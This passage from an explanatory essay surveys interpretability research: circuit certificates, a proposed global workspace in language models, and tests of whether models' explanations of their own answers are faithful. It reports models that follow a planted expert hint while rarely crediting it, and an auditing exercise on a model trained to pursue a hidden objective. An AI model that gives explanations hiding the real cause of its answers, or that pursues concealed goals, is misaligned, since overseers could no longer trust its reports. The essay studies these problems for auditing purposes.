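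A certified circuit might not be the only one that works. If one set of three heads is enough, other sets of three may be too, just as dozens of circuits worked perfectly in the tiny XOR networks. Researchers can check this in a small model. In five of the six older models, He and colleagues tested every pair of heads and found exactly one that passed. The certificates also cover only one kind of intervention, replacing the heads' outputs at the last word of a prompt. They show that those heads carry the answer at that point, but not how the model worked it out.

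### Does a language model have a global workspace?

Researchers also make claims about a model's overall architecture. According to the global neuronal workspace theory of the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux, the brain does most of its processing unconsciously, in specialised systems. Information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that makes it available to many of these systems at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes such information as special because people can report it, control it and use it to reason deliberately.

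In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which applies the theory to the company's models. If a model has something that works like a workspace, part of its activity should have five properties:

- The model can put its contents into words.
- The model can control what it contains.
- It carries the steps of reasoning that the model doesn't write down.
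- Later parts of the network can use its contents for many different purposes.
- Routine processing can do without it.

To find this activity, the team built a tool called the Jacobian lens. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how much a pattern of activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, which the team called the J-space. MindBlog reports that the J-space had all five properties. When the team removed it, the model lost its ability to reason flexibly but still wrote fluent text, according to Goltsev's *The Model's Inner Stage* (2026).

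Removing the J-space is an intervention, so it provides stronger evidence than finding concepts in the model's activity. But the five properties are not equally strong evidence. The lens selects activity by its effect on what the model writes, so we should expect the model to be able to put that activity into words. The prediction that removing the J-space impairs reasoning but leaves fluent writing intact could more easily have turned out false. This result is most convincing if removing an equal amount of other activity doesn't have the same effect, because difficult reasoning may be easier to disrupt than fluent writing.

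Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses the company invited from outside experts, including two of the theory's founders. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the J-space as a reportable part of the activity in a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary is closer to a peer review than an independent replication, because they had discussed the work with Lindsey in May and June, and the team was still revising its report, partly in response to their queries.

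Whether such a workspace would be conscious is a separate question that depends on what one takes the theory to require. In the brain, the workspace relies on signals that travel back and forth between distant areas. A language model passes activity through its layers in one direction for each word, although the words it has written become part of its next input. This difference may not matter to someone who thinks consciousness depends only on what a system can use its information for, but it would matter to a supporter of integrated information theory, which holds that two systems that do the same thing can differ in consciousness. As He and colleagues point out, behaviour alone can't settle whether a model has a workspace, so the Anthropic team was right to examine the model's internals.

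### When a model explains its own answer

A language model can also describe its own reasoning, but its description may be wrong. In 2025, Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. In the same year, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models questions with hints to the answers, and the models mentioned using the hints in only a minority of cases.

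*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes a similar test in which the cause of the answer was known. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular answer, which was always wrong. The models then had to explain their choice. The table compares how often they chose the expert's answer with and without that sentence, and gives the share of explanations that credited the expert.

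| Model | Increase in choosing the expert's answer | Explanations crediting the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 percentage points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 percentage points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 percentage points | 6.43% |

Each explanation continued the words "Why did you choose (X)? Because" and stopped after 48 tokens (words or parts of words), which left little room to credit the expert. Eftekharizadeh checked 8,464 explanations for mentions of the expert that the automatic search had missed and found eight, seven of which the limit had cut short. Longer explanations might have credited the expert more often.

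A model that never mentions an expert's opinion may still be using it when it explains its answer, or it may be inventing a plausible reason from the answer alone. Both can produce the same text, so Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence inside the models and proposed pairing every promising result with a control that repeats the procedure without the information in question. If the control does nearly as well, the result is not evidence that the explanation used that information.

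One experiment gave little evidence that the activity it copied between a model's runs carried an expert's opinion. Copying activity from the run in which the model answered the question into the run in which it explained the answer shifted its next-word predictions by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activity from a run in which the expert had chosen a different answer shifted them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activity from another run, whichever answer the expert had chosen.

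Another experiment looked for a direction in the activity of Llama-3.2-3B that tracked which answer the expert had chosen. The direction it found accounted for about 95% of the relevant variation. Removing it had a small but measurable effect on the explanation, about 0.28% as large as the effect of changing the expert's choice. Removing a random direction with similar statistical properties had a smaller effect. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels for the expert's choices and fitted a direction by the same procedure, that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The study's rules required this control to stay clearly below 50%, so the result failed the test.

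A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one version of this test. However, the change along the real direction was roughly three times as large as one control change and twelve times as large as the other, which could explain its larger effect.

The controls can undermine the evidence for a claim that an explanation draws on the real cause of an answer, but they can't show that the claim is false. The model may use the information in a form or at a place that the experiment didn't test, so Eftekharizadeh concludes only that such use is "not established". The standard therefore answers the title's question only in part, because it doesn't specify what would refute the claim itself. The study also covers only fairly small models, so it leaves open whether larger ones have better access to the causes of their answers.

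### Models whose mechanism is known

Researchers can check their methods on a model in which someone has planted a known mechanism. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) cites InterpBench, a collection of partly artificial networks with planted algorithms that interpretability methods have to recover. The mechanisms of these networks are known in advance, as was that of the video-game chip on which Jonas and Kording tried the methods of neuroscience.

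A planted mechanism can also reveal errors in models that predict well. He and colleagues generated random networks and calculated the φ of each one exactly. They then fitted models of the correct form to up to 262,144 observed steps of a network's activity. With the most data, the fitted models predicted the networks' behaviour almost perfectly, but 1% of them still gave a value for φ that was wrong by more than 20%. This happened because φ can jump when a network changes very slightly, so a tiny error in a model may cause a large error in φ.

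Finding a mechanism is harder when researchers don't know what kind to look for. In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. But the successful teams could search the model's training data as well as examine its internals, so their success doesn't show that the internals alone would have been enough.

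Štefánik and colleagues doubt that planted mechanisms reveal much about the most capable models, because the test networks and tasks are so simple and controlled. They have proposed a competition that uses olympiad mathematics instead. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and have to judge whether it would also solve altered versions. In early trials with one model, a classifier that read the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time (give or take about 8 percentage points), and one that used signs of the model's confidence was right 69% of the time (give or take about 10). Guessing would give 50%. Entries are judged against the models' behaviour on the altered problems, so a winning entry would show that someone can predict when a model's reasoning will fail, but not necessarily that they have found out how the model reasons.
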